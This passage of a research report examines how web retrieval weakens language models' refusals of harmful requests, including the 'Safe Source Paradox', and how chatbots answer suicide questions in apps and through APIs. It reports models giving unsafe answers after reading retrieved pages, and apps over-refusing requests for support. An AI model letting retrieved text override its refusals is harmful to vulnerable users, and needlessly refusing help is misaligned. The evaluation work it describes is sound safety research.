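Lee Batchelor of the Mental Health Foundation told McPhee that it was still a positive outcome if people found trusted information that helped them without visiting the charity's site. Charities' material does reach the summaries. Charity Times' *Charities benefitting from AI’s online search revolution revealed* reports that Mind is the main source AI search cites for mental health conditions. Mind also scored 9 out of 10 for visibility in a comparison of 15 charities described in UK Fundraising's *How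 UK charities show up in AI search*. Save the Children's appearances in AI Overviews rose by 303% in a year while its clicks fell. It is unknown whether a citation leads as many people to support as a visit did.

Since December 3, 2026, a UK competition rule has required Google to let publishers, including charities, choose whether its AI features use their content. PPC Land reports that publishers can only opt out whole websites until March 2027, when Google is due to let them opt out individual pages. Until then, a mental health charity that wanted to regain visits to some of its pages would have to remove its whole site from AI Overviews, which would then use other sources to answer the same questions.

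## Does reading retrieved pages make a model less safe?

An assistant that retrieves only harmless pages could still give a harmful answer if reading those pages makes the model less likely to refuse. The three rates introduced earlier don't include such answers, because they count only harmful content that comes from a harmful page. Four research teams have tested this by giving language models harmful requests with and without retrieved text. All four found that retrieval made at least some models less safe, but they disagree about whether harmless text on the subject of the request is enough to cause this.

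The requests cover many kinds of harm, such as fraud, weapons and misinformation. Only one team reports separate results for suicide, so most of this evidence is about refusals in general.

### How much retrieval changes the answers

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered from its own knowledge, and again with the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia that best matched the question. A separate AI model classified the answers as safe or unsafe. With retrieval, eight of the eleven gave unsafe answers much more often. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and from 3.6% to about 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

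The other three models changed little, for different reasons. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to no more than about 1% of questions with or without retrieved documents. Zephyr, which lacked safety training, already gave unsafe answers to nearly 40% without them. Google's Gemma-7B looked safe because it was poor at using documents. In a separate test, it refused to answer 22% of harmless questions even though the paragraphs it was given contained the answers.

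Most of the increase in unsafe answers occurred when the retrieved documents were safe. An and colleagues counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if any of them contained a harmful answer to the question, and 94.7% of the sets were safe. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time with a safe set and 31.5% of the time with an unsafe one. But because safe sets were so much more common, 1,000 questions would produce about 75 unsafe answers with safe sets and 17 with unsafe sets. Without any documents, the model would have given about three unsafe answers to the same 1,000 questions.

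In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested models that worked more like a search assistant, writing their own queries and searching either Wikipedia or the open web. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four small open models, which anyone can download and run, 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmful tasks designed for AI systems that use the web. On average across the five models and three search set-ups, refusals fell from 97% to 80% for the unsafe prompts and from 84% to 61% for the web tasks.

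A model can give a harmless answer to an unsafe prompt, so fewer refusals do not always mean more harm. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of the unsafe prompts without retrieval and between 85% and 89% with it. Its average safety score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.93 to about 4.75. Retrieval made no significant difference to the safety of its answers to harmless prompts.

Most of the change came with the first retrieved document. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents and let one model search in several rounds, its refusals fell only slightly further. Making the searches more accurate did not restore the refusals. An and colleagues also found that one document could change a model's behaviour, but in their tests additional documents tended to increase the risk.

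Yu and colleagues compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and emphasise that refusals fell at every size when the models could search, but the drop was considerably smaller in larger models. With Wikipedia search, refusals of the unsafe prompts fell from 99% to 68% in the smallest model and from 100% to 94% in the largest. On the web tasks, the largest model's refusals still fell from 91% to 70%. The difference between sizes makes it risky to apply the figures for small models to commercial assistants, which probably use much larger ones.

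### When the answer is in the text

These experiments let a search system choose the documents, so what the models read varied from question to question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear on Wikipedia, each under four conditions: with no documents, with an article containing the answer, with articles on the same subject that didn't contain the answer, and with random harmless articles. The table shows how often each model gave the specific harmful information requested.

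| Model | No documents | Answer in the text | Related text without the answer | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model gave the harmful information far more often when the text contained it. Part of the increase occurred because the text supplied answers that a model couldn't otherwise have given correctly, even when it complied with the request. But AI judges that assessed only whether the answers were harmful also found that all five models gave harmful answers most often when the text contained the information.

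The low figures for random text are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers told the models to use only the documents, and the models often replied that the documents did not contain the information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish this from a refusal on safety grounds. The difference matters for someone who is suicidal, because a model that only reports a failed search may not offer the support it might if it recognised the danger.

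All the harmful answers in this experiment came from an encyclopedia, so an assistant that avoided every pro-suicide page could still put information about suicide methods into the model's context.

### The results for suicide and self-harm

The questions included 20 about suicide and 20 about self-harm. Across all models and conditions, at least two of the three AI judges flagged 18.5% of the answers about suicide and 16.0% of those about self-harm as unsafe. The rate across all subjects was 17.4%, so the models were not noticeably more careful about suicide than about other harms.

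The models differed in ways the averages don't show. When the answer was in the text, Ministral and Qwen became more willing to answer questions about suicide and self-harm, while Gemma, Llama and Phi remained relatively safe. For most models, retrieval had its largest effects on technical subjects such as explosives and cyberattacks. Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest this is because models need the documents more for those subjects.

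With only 20 questions, one changed answer moves a model's rate of unsafe answers by five percentage points. Even an increase from four unsafe answers to eight could depend on which questions the researchers happened to include. The rate also depends on the judge, as one flagged 11.8% of the suicide answers and another flagged 22.5% of the same answers.

The questions also differ from what many people at risk would write. An AI model generated them from Wikipedia articles to represent requests that someone might misuse, and each had a specific harmful answer. The study therefore provides little evidence about messages that mix distress, ambivalence and a request for information.

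### Pages that argue against the request

If models mostly copied harmful material from their sources, a page opposing a harmful request should be safe for them to read. Nawal and colleagues tested this with 320 harmful requests. For each, they looked for up to five real web pages on the subject, ranging from one that opposed the request to one that enabled it, and collected 1,405 pages. Eight open models fetched a page and then answered, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

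The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with a page that enabled the request. With an opposing page, such as a fact-check or a safety warning, it was 2.25, or 25% higher than with no page. Nawal and colleagues call this last increase the Safe Source Paradox.

The 25% is a rise in the average score from 1.80 to 2.25 on a scale of 1 to 5, not the share of refusals that became harmful answers. The change of 0.45 points is more informative than the percentage, which depends on where the scale starts. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, the same change would be a rise of 56%, from 0.80 to 1.25.

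The true rise may also be smaller than 0.45 points, because the midpoints of the confidence intervals that the paper gives for the eight models average about 0.26. For four of the models, the difference between the scores in the main results falls outside the model's interval, possibly because the two calculations cover different sets of requests. The effect was statistically reliable in five models. Scores rose by an average of about 0.70 points in the four Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared with 0.20 in the other four.

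Whether a page was about the subject of the request mattered more than its stance. When the researchers replaced the pages with ones on unrelated subjects, the average score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. The models still had to fetch and read the unrelated pages, so these steps alone could not have caused the increase seen with relevant pages.

A further test on two Qwen models supports this. Nawal and colleagues estimated how likely an answer was to begin like a refusal. In the smaller model, the probability was 83% without a page and 18% with a page opposing the harmful subject. When GPT-4o replaced the words tied to that subject but kept the page's opposition to it, the probability rose to 65%. The test used requests for which the paradox had already occurred, so it helps explain the effect but can't show how common it is.

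The researchers supplied the page in all of these comparisons, so search ranking played no part. In a separate test, they measured how often models chose to fetch a page when given a harmful request and an optional tool. OpenAI's o4-mini did so for 1.4% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7%, while the open models ranged from 5.4% to 85.1%.

Suicide prevention pages discuss suicide and argue against it, so they resemble the opposing pages in this experiment. The study doesn't show whether retrieving them makes a model less safe in a conversation about suicide, because it reports no separate results for suicide. A model may also respond to a crisis page differently than to a fact-check or a workplace safety guide.

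### Is harmless related text enough?

An and colleagues found large increases in unsafe answers even when the documents contained no harmful answer, and Nawal and colleagues found an increase even with pages that opposed the request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found less support for this. When the text was related but did not contain the answer, the share of unsafe answers returned roughly to its original level or fell below it in Gemma, Llama and Ministral, but stayed slightly higher in Phi and clearly higher in Qwen.

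The choice of models explains much of this disagreement. Three models were tested by both Indira Saravanan and Fraser and Nawal and colleagues, and the results for those models agree. In the latter study, opposing pages had a large effect on Qwen-2.5-7B but no reliable effect on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the models that Nawal and colleagues averaged were from the Qwen family, compared with one in five for Indira Saravanan and Fraser, so the same pattern can look like a general rule in one study and an exception in the other.

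The studies also defined harmless text differently. An and colleagues labelled a document unsafe only if two AI judges agreed that it contained a harmful answer, and then corrected false alarms by hand. Some documents with partial answers could therefore have been labelled safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded even partial answers from their related text, so their study was a stricter test of whether the subject alone is enough to make a model less safe.

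Differences in scoring could explain some of the remaining gap. On Nawal and colleagues' five-point scale, an answer that engages with a harmful request scores higher than a refusal, even if it provides little dangerous detail. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe only if two judges flagged it. A model that became slightly more cooperative could therefore score higher on the five-point scale without giving more answers that both judges would flag.

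Yu and colleagues go further than the others and suggest that retrieved text weakens safety largely regardless of its content. Their experiments don't establish this because they varied the number of documents and the accuracy of the search, but did not compare related text with unrelated text for the same harmful requests. The two teams that made this comparison found that unrelated text did not make models less safe overall.

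Harmless related text therefore makes some models less safe, particularly those in the Qwen family, but not all. Text that contains the harmful answer has a larger and more consistent effect.

### Why retrieval might weaken refusals

One explanation is that retrieval changes the task. Developers have mostly trained models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary conversations, but a model with retrieved documents has instructions to find and summarise information. An and colleagues suspect that the model then prioritises being helpful. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that it treats the request as a problem of combining sources, and that instructions to search and answer outweigh those about safety. Neither team tested this directly.

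There is stronger evidence that related text brings out knowledge the model already has. In cases of the Safe Source Paradox, Nawal and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in two Qwen models' answers did not appear in the retrieved page. The answers shared more words with what the same models wrote from memory once their refusals were disabled. An and colleagues also observed models adding their own knowledge despite instructions to use only the documents. In other cases, the model reversed a source's purpose. One model used a document about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting that denial.

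The timing of the fetch also seems to matter. Nawal and colleagues found that the average score was 2.66 when a model fetched a page after receiving a harmful request and 2.44 when it had fetched the same page in an earlier turn. They call this difference commitment bias, because a model that has already begun acting on a request seems less likely to refuse it. The average was 2.47 when they put the text directly in the request, with no fetching.

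The search query a model writes can lead it towards a harmful answer. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeSearch* that models with search produced harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without it. The rate was considerably higher when a model had written an unsafe query than when all its queries were safe. This is a correlation, so a dangerous request might have caused both the query and the answer. Still, it suggests that rewriting a question, as many assistants do, can make answers safer or less safe.

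A long context alone does not explain the loss of safety. Earlier research found that models behave less safely when they have a lot of text to process, and An and colleagues' results with additional documents are consistent with this. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser's random articles were also often long, and models were safest when given them.

### Which safeguards the researchers tested

Yu and colleagues added instructions telling their systems to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. The instructions restored about a third of the refusals lost to retrieval on the unsafe prompts and about half on the web tasks. On average, the systems refused 97% of the unsafe prompts without retrieval, 80% with retrieval, and 86% with retrieval and the instructions. For the web tasks, the figures were 84%, 61% and 73%. Despite this partial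 recovery, Yu and colleagues conclude that such instructions fail to prevent the loss of safety.

A more explicit check may work better. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested how models respond when a user supplies harmful text and asks for an otherwise harmless task. Telling the models to judge the text's safety first reduced harmful responses sharply in every model, and to below 5% in several. The models could recognise harmful material but did not always do so without being asked. The test did not involve web search, so it is only indirect evidence about search assistants.

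Nawal and colleagues tested a filter that checked pages before the model read them. It flagged only 39% of the pages that most fully enabled a request and 19% of the opposing pages. This is a serious weakness if a page can increase risk without containing anything harmful. A filter that read only the request flagged 97% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones in a comparison set. When a filter read the page as well, the detection rate fell to 86%. The harmful requests came from a standard test set, so these rates may not apply to messages from people in distress.

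Checking the finished answer with a filter was the most effective of the measures that did not change the request. It reduced the share of harmful answers from 46% to 5% with retrieval and from 25% to 4% without, which removed most of the harm that retrieval had added. But the filter's false-positive rate was higher with retrieval, at 21% to 25%, compared with 7% to 9% without. In a service for people at risk, false positives could block useful information about where to find support.

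Shortening the pages helped less. In six models, full pages raised the average harm score by 0.92 points over no retrieval, selected passages by 0.88, and summaries by 0.58. Summaries and passages usually keep the page's subject, which seems to be what matters. The system that selected the passages chose them for relevance to the harmful request, so it would tend to keep the most closely related parts.

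A search assistant can't easily fetch a page before the request arrives, because it needs the request to know what to look for. Fetching first would be more practical for an assistant that works with a document the person has already opened. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, the two-step design also answered more factual questions correctly (85%, compared with 69%), so the added safety did not make it less useful.

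Training models specifically for search has produced the largest improvement so far. Zhan and colleagues first showed that training a model only to answer questions correctly could make its search-based answers up to three times as harmful as those of the original model without search. They then trained models on a mixture of ordinary and harmful questions, with a reward for safe queries as well as safe answers. For harmful questions, the main goal was to maximise the average of:

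Safety × helpfulness

Safety is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, while helpfulness runs from 1 to 4. An unsafe answer scores 0 overall however useful it is, a bare refusal scores low, and a safe answer that offers relevant alternatives scores highest. Training a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on this score reduced harmful answers by more than 90% across three sets of harmful requests. The model remained about as good at answering ordinary questions as one trained only for usefulness. Developers thus seem able to largely correct the weakening of refusals, at least for the kinds of requests in these tests.

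The same formula is a better way to score answers about suicide than counting refusals. A refusal that ends the conversation may be safe in the narrow sense that it reveals nothing, but it does little to help the person asking. Zhan and colleagues did not test their model with people at risk or report results for suicide, so nobody knows whether its safe alternatives would help someone in a crisis.

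Stronger safeguards can also make models refuse too often. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how harmful text in the context can lead a model to refuse a harmless question. The effect depends partly on how many of the documents are harmful and how they are arranged. A bereaved relative or a student researching prevention could miss useful information because the search returned one harmful page.

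### How far the results apply to current assistants

Most of the commercial models tested held up better than the small open ones. Nawal and colleagues tested opposing pages on six closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Excluding copyright requests, the average score rose for all six, but the rise for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was between 0.07 and 0.09 points, too small to matter much in practice. The score rose by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

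GPT-4o's increase from 3.6% to about 13% in An and colleagues' study shows that a widely used commercial model could also become much less safe. Yu and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator agent, a complete product that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It refused 79% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 97% for a baseline model without tools. Operator could do much more than read pages, so retrieval may have caused only part of that gap.

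*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) studied an earlier step, the decision to fetch a page for a harmful request. The main behavioural pattern in seven small open models also appeared in three closed ones. According to the paper, the rates could differ in larger models and in products with their own safety rules for using tools.

The four main experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones, and no comparable public test of the models behind today's leading assistants seems to exist. The experiments therefore can't show whether better safety training has removed the effect or longer, more independent searches have made it worse.

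All four experiments relied mainly on AI judges. The judges agreed fairly well with human raters in the researchers' checks, but those checks covered harmful requests in general. A judge that looks for prohibited content may miss an answer that is cold, discouraging or badly timed for someone who is suicidal. It may also flag an answer that discusses suicide openly to help. No vulnerable people took part, and the experiments used single requests or short exchanges rather than the long conversations people can have with an assistant.

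AI providers' terms of service are one obstacle to better evidence. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have violated those terms, and they could have lost access. They have asked researchers inside the companies to run the same questions and publish the results.

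## How do public assistants answer questions about suicide?

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other public chatbots tens of thousands of questions about suicide. By contrast, the laboratory experiments on retrieval mostly used other harmful requests. Some of the chatbots' answers came from the products people use, but the researchers rarely recorded whether a chatbot had searched the web before answering.

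### Thirty questions rated by clinicians

Ryan McBain of RAND, a US research organisation, led a test that other researchers have since reused. His team wrote 30 questions about suicide, covering statistics and policy, the process of an attempt, and advice for someone with suicidal thoughts (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated each question from 1 to 5 for the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The team then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and sorted the 9,000 answers into direct and nondirect. Refusals, generalities and referrals to help counted as nondirect.

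None of the chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude directly answered every very-low-risk question, but Gemini directly answered only 25% of the very-low-risk questions, which included requests for basic statistics.

For questions between the extremes of risk, the clinicians' ratings had little to do with whether the chatbots answered directly. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. It often declined to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, yet it answered some questions about lethality. Claude directly answered 69% of the high-risk questions and Gemini 20%. HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct response did not differ significantly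 between very-low-risk questions and those rated low, medium or high risk.

The 9,000 answers cover only 30 questions, five of them high-risk. Asking each question 100 times measures how consistently a chatbot answers it, but doesn't widen the range of questions tested. If a chatbot reversed its answers to one high-risk question, its high-risk rate would change by 20 percentage points.

### The same model in an app and through an API

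The public uses companies' AI models through an app or website, while developers send text to the models from their own software through an application programming interface (API). The app may add instructions, filters and ready-made crisis messages that the API lacks.

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers models gave on their public websites with those they gave through APIs. In February and March 2026, they put McBain's 30 questions to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Each model answered every question 100 times on its website and 100 times through an API, for a total of 30,000 answers.

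An automated browser entered the questions on the websites, starting afresh each time and with memory features off where possible. The researchers also entered some questions by hand and got closely matching results. They used no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can give a model) when asking through the APIs. An AI model then labelled each answer direct or nondirect, without being told which chatbot had written it.

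The table gives the share of direct responses at each risk level, calculated from the study's counts for individual questions.

| Clinicians' risk rating | Number of questions | Direct in apps | Direct through APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 99% | 100% |
| Low | 5 | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 10 | 71% | 87% |
| High | 5 | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high | 6 | 4.6% | 24.8% |

Across all 30 questions, 62.2% of app answers and 77.4% of API answers were direct. The gap was widest for the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous. Only Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often in its app (76.7%) than through its API (71.0%). Cantor and colleagues found that the API's default safety filters did not explain this.

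The apps gave 138 direct responses to very-high-risk questions, a rate of 4.6%, but 125 of them were to a single question, and most of those came from one chatbot. Without that question, the apps' rate would be about 0.5% and the APIs' about 14%, so the apps would still answer directly much less often than the APIs.

Labelling errors also matter when the rate is this low. The AI model and human raters disagreed on three of 60 sampled answers to very-high-risk questions (5%) and six of 60 to high-risk questions (10%).

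404 Media reports that for the earlier test, McBain's team reached the models in October 2024 through Microsoft, Amazon and Google cloud services, which are meant for developers. Its results should therefore be compared with the API column, although Cantor and colleagues, who include McBain, cite the test as an example of research on what end users see. For the three companies in both tests, direct responses to very-high-risk questions rose from none in 2024 to 21% in 2026. Direct responses to high-risk questions fell from 78% to 61% for OpenAI's models but rose from 69% to 95% for Anthropic's and from 20% to 65% for Google's.

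The two tests used different versions of the models, and people coded the first set of answers while an AI model coded the second, so these changes don't reliably show whether the models got better or worse. They do suggest that a newer model is not necessarily more reluctant to answer dangerous questions when it runs without an app's protections.

### Why the gap matters for search products

A search tool built on one of these models starts out behaving much like the API. Unless its developer adds safeguards, it may answer questions that the model's own app would refuse. Cantor and colleagues expect products with custom instructions to usually fall between the two sets of rates.

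Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish safeguards in the model, such as its training, from safeguards in the product, such as referrals to crisis services. A developer who uses the model through an API gets the model's safeguards but not necessarily the product's, and small developers may lack the clinical knowledge to build their own. People may also disclose suicidal thoughts to products that aren't about mental health. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells an AI-powered video game character about suicidal thoughts.

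Even apps sold for emotional support may lack adequate crisis responses. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services.

Retrieved pages also weakened refusals in many of the laboratory experiments. Most of the models in those experiments ran outside a consumer app, so they may have given harmful answers more often than the public would see. The missing app safeguards and the retrieved text could reinforce each other's effects, but no published test seems to have measured them together.

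Outsiders can't easily tell which safeguards produce an app's results. According to Cantor and colleagues, Anthropic and xAI publish their chatbots' standing instructions, but OpenAI and Meta do not. These instructions are only one part of an app, and companies can change any part without announcing it.

### When a direct response is harmful

A high rate of direct responses is desirable for some questions. If someone says they have suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, an answer that gives a crisis line and encourages them to call counts as direct, while one that declines to help but mentions where support is available counts as nondirect.

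By that standard, some apps were too cautious. One never directly answered two questions asking for advice about suicidal thoughts in 200 attempts, although the same model answered both every time through its API. Across the five questions about support, 72.4% of app answers were direct, compared with 91.2% through APIs. The layers that made the apps safer on dangerous questions may also have made them less useful to people asking for help.

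Cantor and colleagues are mainly concerned about the 11 questions on the lethality of an attempt. Apps answered these directly 23.9% of the time and APIs 47.7%. In the apps, direct answers to these questions made up 1,317 of the 9,325 direct responses, or 14%. The rest concerned statistics, policy, support or access to means. Direct answers about access to means can also be dangerous, so 14% is not an estimate of all the harmful answers.

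The study did not grade the severity of direct responses. A direct response about lethality could range from a general statistic to practical detail. One of the high-risk questions asks for the chatbot's opinion, so a direct response to it could be an argument against suicide. Among direct responses to high- and very-high-risk questions, 73.9% in the apps and 64.4% through APIs also referred the person to crisis services or a mental health professional, though a referral doesn't remove method information from an answer.

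*Between Help and Harm* (2025) used a finer scale, from harmful to fully appropriate, to rate three models' answers to user messages from 12 public datasets. Such a scale can give low scores to cold refusals as well as dangerous details, whereas McBain's two categories treat a refusal and a compassionate referral alike.

### Chatbots connected to a search engine

In *The Goldilocks Zone*, Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025) reused ten queries from the 2021 comparison of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, making their experiment the closest link between search audits and chatbot tests. Between February and May 2024, they entered each query three times into five AI tools, and two clinical psychologists coded the 30 answers from each tool. One tool, Microsoft's Copilot, was connected to Bing and gave links with its answers.

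Eight of Copilot's 30 answers contained harmful content, compared with none of the 120 answers from the other tools (two public versions of ChatGPT, an institutional version of GPT-4, and Gemini). Most of Copilot's harmful content was in the links. In one case, Copilot declined to answer and encouraged the person to seek help, but the links below the text led to harmful information, so checking only the text would have made the answer look safe.

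In another answer, Copilot's text itself included harmful statements, followed by links that ranged from harmful to irrelevant. Van Meter and colleagues did not distinguish between text that Copilot took from web pages and text that its model wrote. They also did not classify the linked sites by their stance on suicide, so their result does not measure how often the links led to pro-suicide sites.

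Copilot was built on OpenAI's models, but the three other OpenAI-based tools in the test produced no harmful content. This is consistent with search adding a risk that the model alone did not pose, but the products also differed in their instructions and filters, and 30 answers from ten queries are too few to establish a rate. Both companies have since replaced the models.

The other tools avoided harm but were not very helpful. Neither the public versions of ChatGPT nor the institutional GPT-4 gave a crisis number in any of their 90 answers. Gemini gave one in 29 of its 30 answers but expressed support in only six. When Van Meter and colleagues asked ChatGPT how to think more positively while depressed, it offered a detailed plan based on established treatment. When they asked how to do so while suicidal, it said it wasn't equipped to help and recommended professional or emergency support.

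### Questions in a teenager's voice

Young people may ask about themselves by describing a friend. Campbell, Babb and colleagues used this approach in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2025). They wrote a short conversation in the style of a teenager worried about a suicidal friend, drawing on the literature and their own work with young people. No teenagers wrote the messages or took part in the test.

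In March 2023, the team tried ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. According to the study's table, all three gave a suicide hotline number, but only Bing Chat gave the short national number used in the United States and suggested further resources. Two school counsellors rated Bing Chat's empathy as medium and the other two chatbots' empathy as high. Bing Chat's connection to a search engine might explain its better resources, but one conversation with each chatbot isn't enough to establish that.

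The team repeated the exercise in summer 2024 with newer chatbots and two additional questions. The answers were generally more comprehensive, covered warning signs and ways to support someone in crisis in more detail, and displayed the national hotline more prominently. These findings are useful for understanding how chatbots advise someone who wants to help a friend, but they are little evidence of whether the chatbots would have disclosed method information, because nothing in the conversation asked for it.

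### What chatbots leave out

Harmful information is only part of the risk for someone in a crisis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 9, 2026) reports on research showing that chatbots recognise distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. The date and findings match *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test by Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations for AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of the test's 718 conversations.

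Clinicians also revised or wrote the criteria for a good answer to each conversation, such as recognising the danger or suggesting a suitable crisis service. Three AI judges decided whether each of 25 models had met the criteria. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 70.3% for resources, but only 46.0% for calming the crisis. A model could therefore look safe in a test for harmful answers and still respond inadequately.

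In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one resource-related action that the clinicians had specified. In a sample of 200 of these incomplete responses, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The 5.5% that offered no route correspond to about 2% of all conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis.

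Longer answers tended to score higher, partly because they had more room to meet the criteria. Adjusting for length moved the top model down to seventh place. The resource failures were about as common in long answers as in short ones, so brevity does not explain them.

One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the person's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A scoring system that rewards refusals would have counted all of these empty responses as safe.

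How an assistant responds after a referral also matters, because many people decline the referral. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people with experience of suicidal thoughts avoid helplines for fear of involuntary psychiatric treatment. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times.

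The first reply included a referral to outside help in 99.7% of conversations. The least persistent chatbots almost always stopped recommending help after the user's first refusal, while the most persistent usually continued through all ten refusals. Newer versions were less persistent than older ones in all five product lines that allowed a comparison.

A chatbot that keeps urging people to seek outside help does not necessarily give better care. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it, and the most persistent chatbot rarely asked about the person's safety after a change of subject. The less persistent chatbots more often presented themselves as the person's source of support. Nepal and colleagues do not claim to know how often a chatbot should repeat a referral, and no trial has established this.

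Other tests suggest that chatbots handle explicit signs of risk better than indirect ones. Mpathic, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems, ran 300 role plays written by clinicians, each lasting 10 to 15 turns. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risks were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

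### Whether the chatbots were searching

The studies rarely report whether the chatbot searched the web or which pages it used, so readers usually can't tell whether information about suicide methods in an answer came from a web page or from the model's training.

| Study | How researchers reached the chatbots | Web search | Web sources recorded | What they scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | Developer services | Not reported | Not reported | Direct or nondirect |
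| Cantor and colleagues | Apps and APIs | Not reported, though some answers mention searches | Not reported | Direct or nondirect, and crisis referrals |
| Van Meter and colleagues | Public tools and one institutional tool | Part of Copilot, not reported for the others | Links coded as part of the answer | Harmful content, support and crisis numbers |
| Campbell and colleagues | Public chatbots | Part of Bing Chat and Copilot, not reported for the others | No | Tone, hotlines and other resources |
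| Rein and colleagues | API access | No search tool described | No | Clinicians' criteria |
| Nepal and colleagues | API access | No search tool described | No | Referrals and replies after refusal |

Two of the nondirect chatbot responses that Cantor and colleagues give as examples mention a search that failed to find the information. These answers might have been direct if the search had returned a different page. Cantor and colleagues put them in the same category as deliberate refusals, although the model had not necessarily detected any danger. Some of the apparent safety may therefore depend on what a search happened to find.

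Web search could also affect the comparison between apps and APIs. Many consumer apps can search automatically, while a developer usually has to add a search tool. If the apps searched more often, the gap between app and API responses reflects both safeguards and search. Search might explain why Gemini gave more direct responses in its app, but nobody has tested this.

A better test would compare the same app's answers to the same questions with search on and off. Researchers would save the search queries, cited pages and full answers, and clinicians would judge harm and support separately. Until someone runs this test, the existing chatbot tests can show how often some products answer dangerous questions, but not how much web search contributes to those answers.

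### Counting answers instead of pages

The rates in these tests can't be compared directly with the percentages in search audits. Search audits classify pages that a person may or may not open, mostly by whether they encourage suicide. Chatbot tests classify the answer itself, and Cantor and colleagues measured whether it gave what the question requested. Comparing their 4.6% for very-high-risk questions with the 7% of Google results that were harmful in 2021 therefore doesn't show that apps are safer.

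Search audits mostly use short phrases, but Van Meter and colleagues point out that people are likely to write to a chatbot differently. They used search phrases for both search and Copilot, which makes the comparison fairer but may not reflect how people use Copilot.

In the 2021 audit, 22% of Bing's results were harmful. In 2024, 27% of Copilot's answers to the English queries from that audit contained harmful content. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an answer could include several links and counted as harmful if even one of them was. If every answer had five links, each with an independent 22% chance of being harmful, about 71% of answers would contain at least one harmful link (1 − 0.78⁵). If the harmful links all appeared together in the same answers, the share could be as low as 22%.

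Copilot's 27% is near the lower end of that range. Copilot may have selected safer pages than Bing listed, or the harmful pages may have clustered around a few queries. There is some evidence for clustering, since three of the ten queries were the most likely to produce harmful answers. Differences in date and coding add to the uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows that a search assistant can give people harmful links, but not whether it does so more or less often than an ordinary results page.

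## Which measures reduce exposure, and do they reach assistants?

Search companies and charities have mostly tried four measures: showing a helpline notice, demoting harmful pages, helping prevention pages rank higher, and buying advertisements that offer help. Unlike demotion, a notice or an advertisement doesn't move the harmful page down the results, so it reduces exposure only if the person follows the offer of help instead. All four measures depend on a results page, which people who ask an assistant may never see.

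### When helpline notices appear

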